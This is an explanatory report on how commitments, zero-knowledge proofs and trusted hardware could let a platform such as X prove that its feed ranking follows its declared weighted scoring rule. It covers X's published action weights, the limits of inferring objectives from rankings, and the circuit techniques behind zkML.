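# Proving cryptographically that a ranking system optimizes its declared objective

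## How a feed is ranked, and the tools for proving things about hidden software

A ranking system is software that chooses which items a person sees and puts them in order. Social networks, video services, search engines and shops all run one, and most of the large ones now use a machine-learning model that predicts how each person will react to each item. Companies often state publicly what their system aims to do, such as show posts that a user is likely to reply to. This is the platform's declared objective. Outsiders can do little to check it because the model and its data are secret. Cryptographers have spent four decades on the similar problem of how one party can convince another of a fact about data it will not reveal, and in recent years researchers have begun to apply the results to machine-learning models. How far those methods can make a declared objective checkable depends on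 what a feed computes.

### One request through X's For You feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published the code of its "For You" feed in instalments. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported the first release of the current system on 20 January 2026, and larger releases followed in May and August. X (2026) describes the stages in the text that accompanies the May code.

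When a viewer requests their feed, the server fetches the list of accounts they follow and a record of their recent likes, replies and other actions. It then collects candidates, meaning posts that might appear, from two main sources. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows. A search called Phoenix retrieval finds posts from accounts they don't follow. One neural network turns the viewer into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The search multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to measure how well the post fits the viewer, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

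Next the server attaches details to each candidate (text, author, length of any video). It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer wrote or has already seen, and posts that come from a blocked account or contain a muted word. The rest go to the ranking model, which is also part of Phoenix. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from xAI's language model Grok-1. For each candidate, it estimates how likely this viewer is to like, reply to, repost or report the post, among other actions. A formula combines those estimates into a single score, and the server sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top of the list.

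The model makes predictions for each candidate post using the viewer's history but not the other candidates in the batch, so anyone with the model could recompute the predictions for one post alone.

The number of posts the model scores per request is harder to determine because X's description gives no count. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at about 1,700 posts per timeline, but they read the code X published in 2025, before the rewrite. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, the present system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. Early filters remove some candidates before the model scores them, so a fair working figure for a fresh request is one thousand to a few thousand scored posts. But the server stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and if the viewer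 refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, it reuses the stored scores instead of repeating the usual retrieval and scoring.

Other feeds work in much the same way, with different numbers. Meta (2026) describes a retrieval system, SilverTorch, that finds items close to a user's interests, removes ineligible ones, makes a first estimate of engagement and passes a shortlist to ranking, all in under 100 milliseconds. Rojas (2026), citing Meta's system card, reports that Instagram's Explore page cuts 1,500 candidates to 100 before the main ranking starts, a far shorter shortlist than X's. If a platform had to prove every score it computed, Explore would need perhaps a tenth or a twentieth as many proofs per request as For You.

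### The scoring rule

The formula that turns predictions into one number is the scoring rule. X's has this form:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · pₐ(u, i)

Here u is the viewer, i is the post, and a is any action the model predicts, such as like, reply or "not interested". The model estimates the probability pₐ(u, i) that u will take action a on seeing i. X's staff set the action weight wₐ to express how much that action should count, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for unwelcome ones. The sign Σₐ means that the program multiplies each probability by its action weight and adds up the products.

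X's May description lists fifteen actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, a few of which are quantities rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post (each predicted second adds 0.004). For 2,000 candidates, the system therefore makes about 120,000 predictions to fill one screen.

The rule is older than the present system. In 2023 Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a version of it in a file that Twitter had released, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* recounts. By the figures from that time which Bekavac and Mayer repeat, a reply carried 27 times the weight of a like. The values then disappeared from view. The 2025 code contained 30 action weights, every one with a default of zero, and the January 2026 release left them out altogether. They came back in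 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, went through the new configuration file, which includes these:

| Predicted action | Action weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
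| Report | −234 |

This example uses invented probabilities and ignores all other actions. The model gives one post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". Its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001, or about 0.057. A second post has only a 4% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reply, and the same 0.1% chance of "not interested". It scores about 0.127 and ranks higher. If its chance of "not interested" rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, its score would fall just below zero. A small change in the predicted chance of a rare action can therefore decide where a post ranks, and outsiders cannot see the part of the system that makes these predictions.

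The formula multiplies each action's weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and it doesn't count past reports. When the August figures came out, many readers divided 234, for a report, by 0.5, for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. X also explained that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so reports need a large weight to noticeably affect the score. On those averages, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

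X keeps changing the values in its scoring rule, so any claim about the rule needs a date. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, about a release from after late November, lists five successive values for "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and puts the current value for a like at 0.708.

Nor is the sum the last word on a post's place. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a series of hand-written adjustments that follow it:

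- If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the program squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, so that bad posts sort below the others but keep their order among themselves.
- It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
- Repeated posts by one author lose ground. The second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the multiplier 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k counts the author's earlier posts in the list.
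- Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- Within roughly the top 150, a selection step passes over some high-scoring posts because they resemble others too closely.

The action weights can also vary. If the viewer and the poster follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20.

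After selection, a second set of filters removes posts that X has classed as spam, violent or otherwise unfit to show, and keeps only the best-scoring branch of any conversation. The server picks 50 posts when it needs 35 so that these removals leave no gaps. The program that then places advertisements may rearrange ordinary posts to give each advertisement suitable neighbours, and it puts account suggestions in the sixth slot. X describes the system as free of hand-engineered features and most rules of thumb, which is fair for the model's inputs, but many hand-written steps still shape the feed after the weighted sum is computed.

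### What X keeps back, and why

Since the August release, outsiders have known the action weights wₐ in the formula, but they still cannot compute a real score because every pₐ comes from the production model. X has published that model's design but not its learned weights, a very large set of numbers separate from the handful of action weights. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the learned weights among the omissions, along with the retrieval indexes, the way X builds each user's action history, the advertising auction, the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts, and several severity thresholds that X overwrote with the placeholder 9.99. The May release included a miniature Phoenix with two transformer layers, which lets people run the code but does not let them determine what the full-size model would predict.

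Bekavac and Mayer attribute such omissions partly to trade secrecy and the security of the service. Platforms keep ranking logic and weights confidential because a competitor could copy them, and coordinated spammers who knew the moderation thresholds could stay just inside them. Releasing a full copy of the ranking model would carry a greater risk, since a spammer could privately test thousands of drafts on it and post only the highest-ranked one. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suit the platform, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot judge from the release whether a given omission is justified. They also blame the growing use of language models inside the feed. In the 2025 code, X's model Grok can label posts as spam or low quality, and nobody can reconstruct from the code how it arrives at a label or count on a second run to give the same one.

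User data is a separate problem. The model's input is a record of what a person liked, lingered on, muted and reported, which no platform could lawfully or decently publish. Leaving that record out of a release would not fully solve the problem, because the model's weights also contain some of the information. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the retrieval side of Phoenix holds a learned representation of each user in addition to the recent history, so publishing those weights would also disclose something about the users.

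The published material therefore stops well short of the numbers that decide the ranking. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, though Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to let third parties check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The remaining option is to prove things about the hidden part without revealing it.

### Commitments, proofs and attested hardware

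A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of hidden data. For example, a forecaster can write down the predicted winner of an election, seal the name in an envelope and give it to a friend before the polls open. The friend cannot read the name, and the forecaster can no longer change it. The digital version usually relies on a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. To commit to data m, the owner picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(m, r). To open the commitment later, the owner reveals m and r, and anyone can redo the calculation. Without r, a rival who suspected that an action weight was 0.5 could confirm the guess by hashing 0.5 and comparing the result with c. With the common function SHA-256, c takes up 32 bytes whether m is one action weight or a model with billions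 of learned numbers. A platform that publishes c on Monday cannot claim on Friday that a different model was behind it. But nobody can tell from c whether the model is any good, or whether any user's feed comes from it.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish facts about data without revealing the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Suppose Ana has two pens, identical except that one is red and the other green, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the pens, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the pens differ. If they were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right in all twenty of twenty rounds would be one in 2²⁰, about one in a million.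 After those rounds the friend is convinced that the pens differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

Ana is the prover and her friend is the verifier. With a feed, the platform is the prover, and the verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or a user. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties, all of which the pens illustrate. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. Ana can see the colours, so she never fails a round. Soundness means that a prover has at most a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. In most modern systems, this depends on the assumption that the prover cannot solve certain mathematical problems that appear out of reach. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. This holds if the verifier could have produced the whole record of the conversation alone. Ana's friend could have, because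 he knows when he swapped the pens and could have written down all her correct answers without her.

For a hidden model, the statement to prove has roughly this form: "I know weights W and a random number r such that H(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y." The commitment c and the model's design f are public. The input x could be a post and a viewer's history, and the output y could be the predicted probabilities. The verifier checks the proof against c, f, x and y without seeing W. The viewer's history can also stay hidden behind its own commitment.

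Answering twenty rounds of questions from each of millions of users would be impractical for a platform, so working systems remove the conversation. The prover derives the "coin tosses" by hashing its own earlier messages, so it cannot choose the results. A proof of this kind that is also short and quick to check is called a zk-SNARK. The smallest are a few hundred bytes, and a laptop can check one in milliseconds. Producing one takes much more computing, because the prover must first rewrite the whole computation as a circuit, a long list of equations over whole numbers in a finite field.

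Soundness applies only to the exact statement being proved. A valid proof that the committed model gave a post a score of 0.127 does not establish that X used that score to order anyone's feed, or that X trained the model in the way it describes.

Remote attestation relies on hardware instead. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation is a statement, signed with a key inside the chip, that identifies the software the TEE has loaded. A platform could run its ranking code in a TEE, and an auditor who had inspected that code could compare its hash with the one in the signed statement. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that nobody has found a way to break the TEE's protections. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither kind of trust,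 but making one takes far more computing than running the program, whereas code in a TEE runs at close to its ordinary speed.

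## What "optimizes its declared objective" could mean as a provable statement

Before a platform can prove that its feed "optimizes its declared objective", someone has to turn the phrase into a precise statement. Proof systems handle statements about public values, which the verifier sees, and hidden values, which only the prover knows. Each statement is expressed as a relation, a test on these values that comes out true or false, and the prover shows that it knows hidden values that pass. X's objective can be expressed this way because it is already a formula. If an objective is written in prose, such as a chatbot maker's promise of helpfulness, someone must first choose a calculation to represent it.

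"Optimizes its declared objective" covers five claims. Three of them, the identity, training and behaviour claims, match what *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls verifiable inference, training and testing, respectively. Ranking adds a scoring claim, and the word "optimizes", read strictly, adds an optimality claim.

| Claim | Public values | Hidden values | Relation |
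|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | c, f, x, y | W, r | H(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y |
| Scoring | c, f, x, action weights wₐ, order i₁ … iₙ | W, r, predictions pₐ | H(W, r) = c; f(W, x) gives the pₐ; s(i) = Σₐ wₐ · pₐ(u, i); s(i₁) ≥ s(i₂) ≥ … ≥ s(iₙ) |
| Training | c, d, Train | W, r, D, q | H(W, r) = c, H(D, q) = d and W = Train(D) |
| Behaviour | c, T, F, v | W, r | H(W, r) = c and F(W, T) = v |
| Optimality | c, d, L | W, r, D, q | H(W, r) = c, H(D, q) = d and, for every other W′, L(W′, D) ≥ L(W, D) |

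As before, c is the commitment to the model's weights W, r is the random number used to make it, and f is the model's design. The input x holds the viewer u's history and the candidates, and y is the model's output. D is the training data, with its own commitment d and random number q. Train is the declared training procedure, including every setting and random choice, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. F is an audit function, T is the test data, and v is the published result. The last row defines optimality for a model, while the version for a ranking compares the order shown with every other order of the same posts.

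### The claims applied to two posts

The action weights reported for X in early December 2026 include 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". This example uses invented probabilities and ignores all other actions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.0151 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0354 − 0.0056 = 0.0298 |

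B ranks first, although the viewer is twice as likely to like A.

A proof of identity would establish that the committed model produced these four probabilities from this viewer's history and these posts. It depends heavily on the commitment. Peng and colleagues also give a shorter relation, f(W, x) − y = 0 with W hidden, which would prove almost nothing by itself because a prover could find weights that produce nearly any output. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) prevents this by having the proof also check each block of weights against a published hash. Even with that check, a platform could compute all four probabilities honestly and still show A first.

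The scoring claim adds the arithmetic and the sorting. For this pair, it would establish that the committed model's predictions and the declared action weights put B above A, but not that the number in the "like" position is a probability of a like. The relation would still hold whatever caused the model to output 0.10 there.

Training can give that number its meaning. A common loss for a predicted probability p is −ln p if the action happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. For post A's prediction of 0.10, the loss would be 2.30 if the viewer liked the post and 0.11 otherwise. The average loss over many such cases is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, so training on recorded likes pushes this output towards the chance of a like.

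Peng and colleagues describe training as a search for the weights with the lowest total loss, but in their account a proof certifies only that the weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a relation of this kind for XGBoost, which builds a model from decision trees. A prover with a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it.

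For the two posts, a training proof would show where the model that predicted 0.10 came from, but not that the data were genuine. If a platform deleted most of the likes on a rival's posts from its records, committed to what remained and trained on it exactly as declared, its proof would still be valid. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) names manipulated data as a major limitation of ZkAudit, a system for proving training step by step.

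The behaviour claim instead compares the prediction with what people did. In ZkAudit, a user chooses an audit function, and the provider runs it on the hidden model or data and publishes the result with a proof. An auditor could collect 10,000 recorded views for which the model predicted a like with a probability of about 10%, and count the likes. A count near 1,000 would support the 0.10 for post A. A count of 300 would mean the predicted probability was more than three times the observed rate, and with a like probability of 0.03, A's score would fall below zero. The result is exact for the test data but only an estimate for other posts, and the estimate depends on the sample being fair and the platform being unable to prepare for it.

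### Optimality is easy to prove for a sorted list

Two posts have only two possible orders. Suppose the viewer always looks at the first post and looks at the second half the time. The expected total is then 0.0298 + 0.5 × 0.0151 = 0.0374 with B first, and 0.0300 with A first. With 35 posts there are about 10⁴⁰ orders, but nobody has to compare them. Let vₖ be the chance that the viewer looks at position k, falling or staying level down the page. If a post sits directly above one with a higher score, swapping them changes the total by

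(vₖ − vₖ₊₁) · (s(iₖ₊₁) − s(iₖ)),

which is never negative. Repeated swaps of this kind turn any list into the sorted one without ever lowering the total. No order can therefore beat the sorted one, and a proof that a list is sorted is also a proof that it is optimal for those scores.

Wang uses two checks to prove that a hidden list is sorted. The first shows that the sorted list contains the same values as the original. The two scores become 151 and 298 when multiplied by 10,000 and rounded, and the check represents them as the product (t − 151)(t − 298), which stays the same if their order changes. If the prover replaced 298 with 299, the new product would equal the old one only at t = 151. The proof system picks t at random after the prover has committed to both lists. If two lists of 2,000 scores contain different scores, their products can be equal for at most 2,000 values of t, out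 of about 2²⁵⁴ in a field of typical size, so a prover who cheats has essentially no chance of passing.

The second check compares neighbours, which is awkward in a finite field because the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the field, 298 − 151 is 147, but 151 − 298 is a very large positive number instead of −147. The prover therefore shows that each difference lies in a range of small numbers. *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for proving the answers to database queries, does this by splitting each number into pieces and looking up each piece in a table. This takes substantially more computation than the first check, and a list of 2,000 posts needs 1,999 comparisons. The proof must also keep each post's identifier attached to its score, or a platform could sort the scores correctly and pair them with the wrong posts. *VerfGraph* handles several columns at once by compressing each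 row into a single number. All this still takes far less computation than proving a large model's predictions for 2,000 posts.

Wang sorts the values in ascending order and takes the k smallest. A feed needs the k largest, which the prover can get with the same method by negating every score.

X's later adjustments to the scores can change the ranking. With the multipliers from the August code, if B came from an account the viewer doesn't follow and B's author already had one post higher in the list, B's score would become 0.0298 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.0140, and A would rank first. An honest platform could not then prove that its feed followed the plain weighted sum. It would have to declare the multipliers as part of the scoring rule, and then the sorting argument would work again.

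The step that skips posts too similar to others is harder to include in a provable statement. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, X's code for this step is experimental and uses a determinantal point process, a formula that favours sets of dissimilar items. The value of a post then depends on the other posts chosen, so sorting no longer guarantees the best set. Finding that set is computationally hard in general, so a platform could realistically prove only that it ran its stated approximation.

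### Optimality is hard to prove for a trained network

A sorted list is optimal only for the predictions used to sort it. Suppose other weights W′ fit the training data better and put A's chance of "not interested" at 0.0005. A's score would then be 0.0429, and A would rank first. To prove the model optimal, the platform would have to show that no other weights fit the training data better.

Unlike the first four claims, which are about particular hidden values that the platform has and can feed into a proof, the optimality claim is about every set of weights the model could have had. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, which is too many to try, and nobody knows a shortcut like the swapping argument that works for networks in general.

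Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, give a reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. They studied whether, for a given network design and dataset, any weights bring the total error down to a given target. They proved that answering this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a real-number solution. The problem is therefore at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe it is harder. The result holds even for a network with two inputs, two outputs and a single hidden layer. Some whole-number datasets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, which a computer cannot store as ordinary decimals.

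The result concerns worst cases, and Bertschinger and colleagues stress that it does not rule out good heuristics. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works well on networks far larger than theirs, but in general it doesn't guarantee how close it gets to the optimum. The main obstacle to proving optimality is therefore that even an honest platform doesn't know whether better weights exist, rather than a limit of cryptography.

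Some simpler models, such as linear ones with a suitable loss, are exceptions because they allow a short certificate of optimality. Another exception is a loss that cannot go below zero, which is at its minimum when it reaches zero. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a two-layer network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit its data exactly, unless two data points contradict each other. For a feed, a perfect fit would mean assigning a probability of 1 to every recorded like and scroll past. A model that did so would have memorized the past and would probably predict new reactions badly, so a platform would not want the lowest training loss.

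A platform could commit to ten alternative models and prove that the one it runs has a lower loss than each of them on a test set chosen by an auditor. This behaviour claim about eleven models is weaker but more useful than the claim that no other model would do better.

### Why one ranking fits many objectives

An outsider might hope to skip the proofs and work out the objective from the rankings. The two posts show the difficulty. Write the action weights as w for a like and −n for "not interested". B ranks first whenever

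0.05w − 0.0001n > 0.10w − 0.001n,

which for positive w simplifies to n/w > 55.6. The December ratio is 78.7. The August weights, 0.5 and −43.2, have a ratio of 86.4, so they also put B first. So would a rule that ignored likes entirely and only tried to avoid annoying people.

Researchers know this problem from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what an agent is maximizing from the way it acts. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three causes, and each has a counterpart in a feed:

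- A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. If all the action weights were zero, every post would tie, and any order would be consistent with the rule.
- Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Doubling all of X's action weights would not move a single post.
- The observed situations may be too few to separate two objectives that really do differ, such as the August and December weights.

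More observations help only with the last of these. For example, post C has a 0.09 chance of a like and a 0.001 chance of "not interested", while post D has a 0.01 chance of a like and no chance of "not interested". The December weights give C 0.0080 and D 0.0071, so C ranks first. The August weights give C 0.0018 and D 0.0050, so D ranks first. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can place an agent in any environment can recover its reward, up to scale and a constant, from a small number of well-chosen experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when an agent's choices include some randomness, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments.

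A feed's auditor is in a worse position than those observers, because choosing C and D required knowing the model's predictions, which X keeps secret. A platform could double the action weight for a like and halve every predicted chance of a like without changing any score. An auditor who sees only the order could not detect the change, however many rankings they collected. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the same kind of limit for several common sources of data, which different reward functions fit equally well even when the data is infinite.

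This problem arose in an audit of Bluesky, a social network whose users can choose among thousands of independently run feeds. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares 64,853 groups of posts with identical text across 250 feeds. In 33% of the groups, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts the feed had never returned before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. None of the 304 other features examined could explain the gap. The gap is well documented, but its cause remains open. A feed might deliberately favour familiar authors, or a model trained only to predict likes might have learned to do so, and the rankings would look much the same in either case.

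Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function used to compute the best behaviour only has to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one. It therefore makes no difference if X doubles all its action weights. But the difference between a rule that counts likes and one that ignores them does matter, even though both put B above A.

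Proofs avoid much of the problem because they cover the calculation as well as its result. The action weights appear in the scoring relation, so the verifier doesn't have to infer them. Some ambiguity remains, because a server still running the August weights would also show B above A, and its owner could truthfully prove the scoring claim for that pair with the December weights. The owner could not do so for C and D, so proofs for many varied requests would catch an outdated or false declaration that a single proof might miss.

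### "And nothing else"

People who hear that a feed maximizes a weighted sum of predicted reactions assume that it maximizes nothing else. This unstated claim is the hardest part of a declaration to prove. Suppose a platform secretly adds a bonus b to the scores of posts by authors it favours, including A's. The order of A and B stays the same as long as b is below 0.0147, the gap between their scores. A larger bonus would also go unnoticed if it applied only to certain topics or only in the week before an election, unless the test data included those cases. Testing can reveal a hidden preference, but a test that finds none rules it out only for the cases tested.

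An audit function can test for a specific preference. For example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest checking whether a recommender is censoring posts. But the auditor has to think of each possibility first, and a platform could secretly favour any number of things.

It is better to replace the negative claim with a positive one, that the order shown is the result of this exact calculation on these exact inputs. The scoring claim has this form. If the public relation does not include a bonus, a payment from an advertiser or a note from the owner, none of them can change the order of the given candidates once the model has made its predictions. This also rules out influences that no auditor has thought of, which testing cannot do.

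The proof covers only what the relation includes. If an earlier stage drops a post E that would have scored 0.05, the proof for A and B remains valid, and the viewer never learns that E should have been on top. A later program could also move A up after the proof is complete. The relation does not exclude preferences in the model's weights either, since a model can learn to give some authors' posts slightly higher predictions, which a correctly applied scoring rule then uses. To cover "and nothing else" in full, the platform would have to include the choice of candidates, the training data and every later adjustment in the relation, and the verifier would need some assurance that no other program changes the feed.

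## Proving that a hidden model produced a ranking

A proof of inference establishes the identity claim, that a committed model turned a given input into a given output. If the circuit also includes the weighted sum and the sorting, the proof establishes the scoring claim too. *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) showed how Twitter could do this for its ranking model. It appeared in April 2023, less than three weeks after Twitter first published its ranking code.

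The platform first commits to its weights. Engineers rewrite the network as a circuit, and a setup program turns the circuit into two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. These steps happen once per model. For each input, the platform runs the model and generates a proof, which the verifier checks.

### Turning a network into equations

Neural networks normally calculate with decimals, but a finite field contains only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. The usual solution is to multiply every number by the same scale factor and round. In another example by Kang and colleagues, a network that classifies handwritten digits is given an image of a 5 and outputs a score of 6,614 for that digit. The scale factor is 512, so the score represents 6,614 ÷ 512, or about 12.92. A negative number such as −5,312 becomes p − 5,312.

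Rounding matters more for a feed than for reading digits, because a feed gives large action weights to rare actions. In the earlier example, posts A and B had chances of "not interested" of 0.001 and 0.0001. At a scale of 512, B's chance rounds to zero and A's rounds to 1/512, almost double its true value. With the December action weights, A's score would fall from 0.0151 to about −0.038. A circuit for a feed therefore needs a much finer scale for these predictions, which makes the proof more work to produce.

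Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scale factors, so the circuit must divide the product by 512 to get back to the original scale. A field has no division with rounding, so the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the circuit checks them by multiplication. To divide 1,000 by 512, the prover supplies 1 and 488, and the circuit checks that 1,000 = 1 × 512 + 488 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 511.

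Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, describe the research version of the software behind the Twitter demonstration. It uses a proof system called halo2, in which a circuit is a grid of cells, each holding one number. Rules called constraints limit what the cells may contain:

- A polynomial constraint makes the cells of a row satisfy an equation.
- A copy constraint makes two cells anywhere in the grid equal, which is how the output of one layer becomes the input of the next.
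- A lookup constraint requires a group of cells in a row to match an entry in a fixed table.

Suppose an artificial neuron has inputs 2 and 3 and hidden weights 4 and −5. Its weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × (−5) = −7. The prover fills a row with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, w₁ = 4, w₂ = −5 and z = −7. These values must satisfy the constraint z − (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂) = 0. The verifier knows this equation but not the hidden numbers in the cells.

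### Gadgets for the steps that are not sums

Networks also use operations that are hard to express as simple equations. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's −7 becomes 0. For each such operation, engineers write a small reusable set of constraints called a gadget.

One gadget for ReLU uses a table of every possible input and its correct output. For 16-bit numbers, the table has 65,536 rows, including (−7, 0) and (7, 7). The prover puts −7 and 0 side by side in the grid and proves that the pair is in the table without revealing which row it matches. The pair (−7, 7) is not in the table, so a proof that used it would fail.

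Another gadget splits the number into binary digits and checks its sign, which needs no table but uses more cells. Chen and colleagues show that the better choice depends on the rest of the circuit. Their example is a grid with ten columns and about a million rows, of which a hundred are empty. For a single ReLU, splitting the number with constraints already in the circuit is most efficient, because it takes only 32 of the empty rows, while a table would add three columns to the whole grid. For 262,144 ReLUs, the same method would need more than eight million rows, so a table would probably be more efficient.

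The larger of two numbers, c = max(a, b), needs one equation and two range checks:

(c − a)(c − b) = 0, with c − a and c − b both between 0 and N − 1.

N, the size of a table of small numbers, is far below p. Posts A and B had scores of 151 and 298 after scaling, so an honest prover sets c = 298. The equation holds because c − b is zero, and the differences 147 and 0 are both in the table. A dishonest prover who sets c = 151 also satisfies the equation, but 151 − 298 becomes p − 147 modulo p, which is not in the table. With c = 299, both differences are in the table, but the equation fails because their product is 148 instead of zero.

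Transformers, including X's current ranking model, also need softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. A single table covering every possible list would be impossibly large, so Chen and colleagues build softmax out of gadgets. The maximum gadget finds the largest number, which is then subtracted from every entry to keep the powers small without changing the shares. A table supplies each power, and the division gadget divides it by the total. If the powers were 1,000 and 400, dividing each by 1,400 and rounding would give 1 and 0, so the circuit first multiplies each power by the scale factor. With a factor of 1,000, the shares come out as 714 and 286.

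Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and the circuit can check a product without repeating the multiplication. The prover computes B = WA outside the circuit. The circuit then multiplies both sides by a list of random numbers r and checks that Br = W(Ar). For example:

W = [1 2; 3 4], A = [5 6; 7 8], B = [19 22; 43 50], r = (1, 10)

Here Ar = (65, 87), and both W(Ar) and Br equal (239, 543). If the prover had changed the 22 in B to 23, the first entry of Br would be 249 and the check would fail. For two matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this check replaces a billion multiplications with about three million. The prover has to commit to B before learning r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong B that passes.

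### Checking every row at once

A filled grid can have millions of rows, and the verifier should not have to look at any of them. The prover treats each column as a polynomial whose values at fixed points are the numbers in its cells. If a constraint holds in every row, a certain combination of these polynomials is zero at every fixed point and is therefore divisible by a publicly known polynomial. The verifier checks that division at one random point. If one row broke the constraint, the check would pass at no more than a few million of the roughly 2²⁵⁴ possible points.

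For this to work, the prover must commit to a polynomial and later prove its value at a point that it could not predict. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, set out the algebra of the most common method, named KZG after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. To prove that f(x) = y, the prover computes

q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − x),

which is a polynomial only if the claim is true. Let f(X) = X² + 1. The claim f(3) = 10 gives (X² − 9)/(X − 3) = X + 3. The false claim f(3) = 11 gives (X² − 10)/(X − 3), which leaves a remainder.

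The prover sends the verifier the values of f and q at a secret number τ, each hidden inside a point on an elliptic curve, rather than the polynomials themselves. Anyone can add such hidden values, and an operation called a pairing allows one multiplication, but nobody can feasibly extract the numbers. The verifier uses the pairing to check that f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − x). The prover can compute the hidden values without knowing τ because a setup procedure has published the powers of τ in the same hidden form.

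In ZKML, the verifier needs the proof, the verification key, the network's design and the public values, such as the commitment and the predictions.

### The Twitter demonstration and ZKML

The early tools could handle only small models. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, January 2023) compared six proof systems on simple networks and argued for building a new prover specifically for machine learning. For the Twitter demonstration that April, Kang and colleagues converted a trained version of the published ranking model design into a circuit and released three finished proofs. A laptop could check one in 8.4 milliseconds. The output was a set of predicted probabilities, which anyone could combine with the action weights to calculate the post's score.

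Twitter had not released its weights, so these proofs established nothing about a real feed. They showed what the company could prove if it chose to. Kang and colleagues also left out the other stages of the feed. They suggested that a user who suspected censorship could request proofs of the scores for the missing post and the posts in their timeline, then compare the scores. In Weiss's (2023) Fortune article on the demonstration, *These researchers are terrified of A.I.*, Kang said that such proofs were no panacea.

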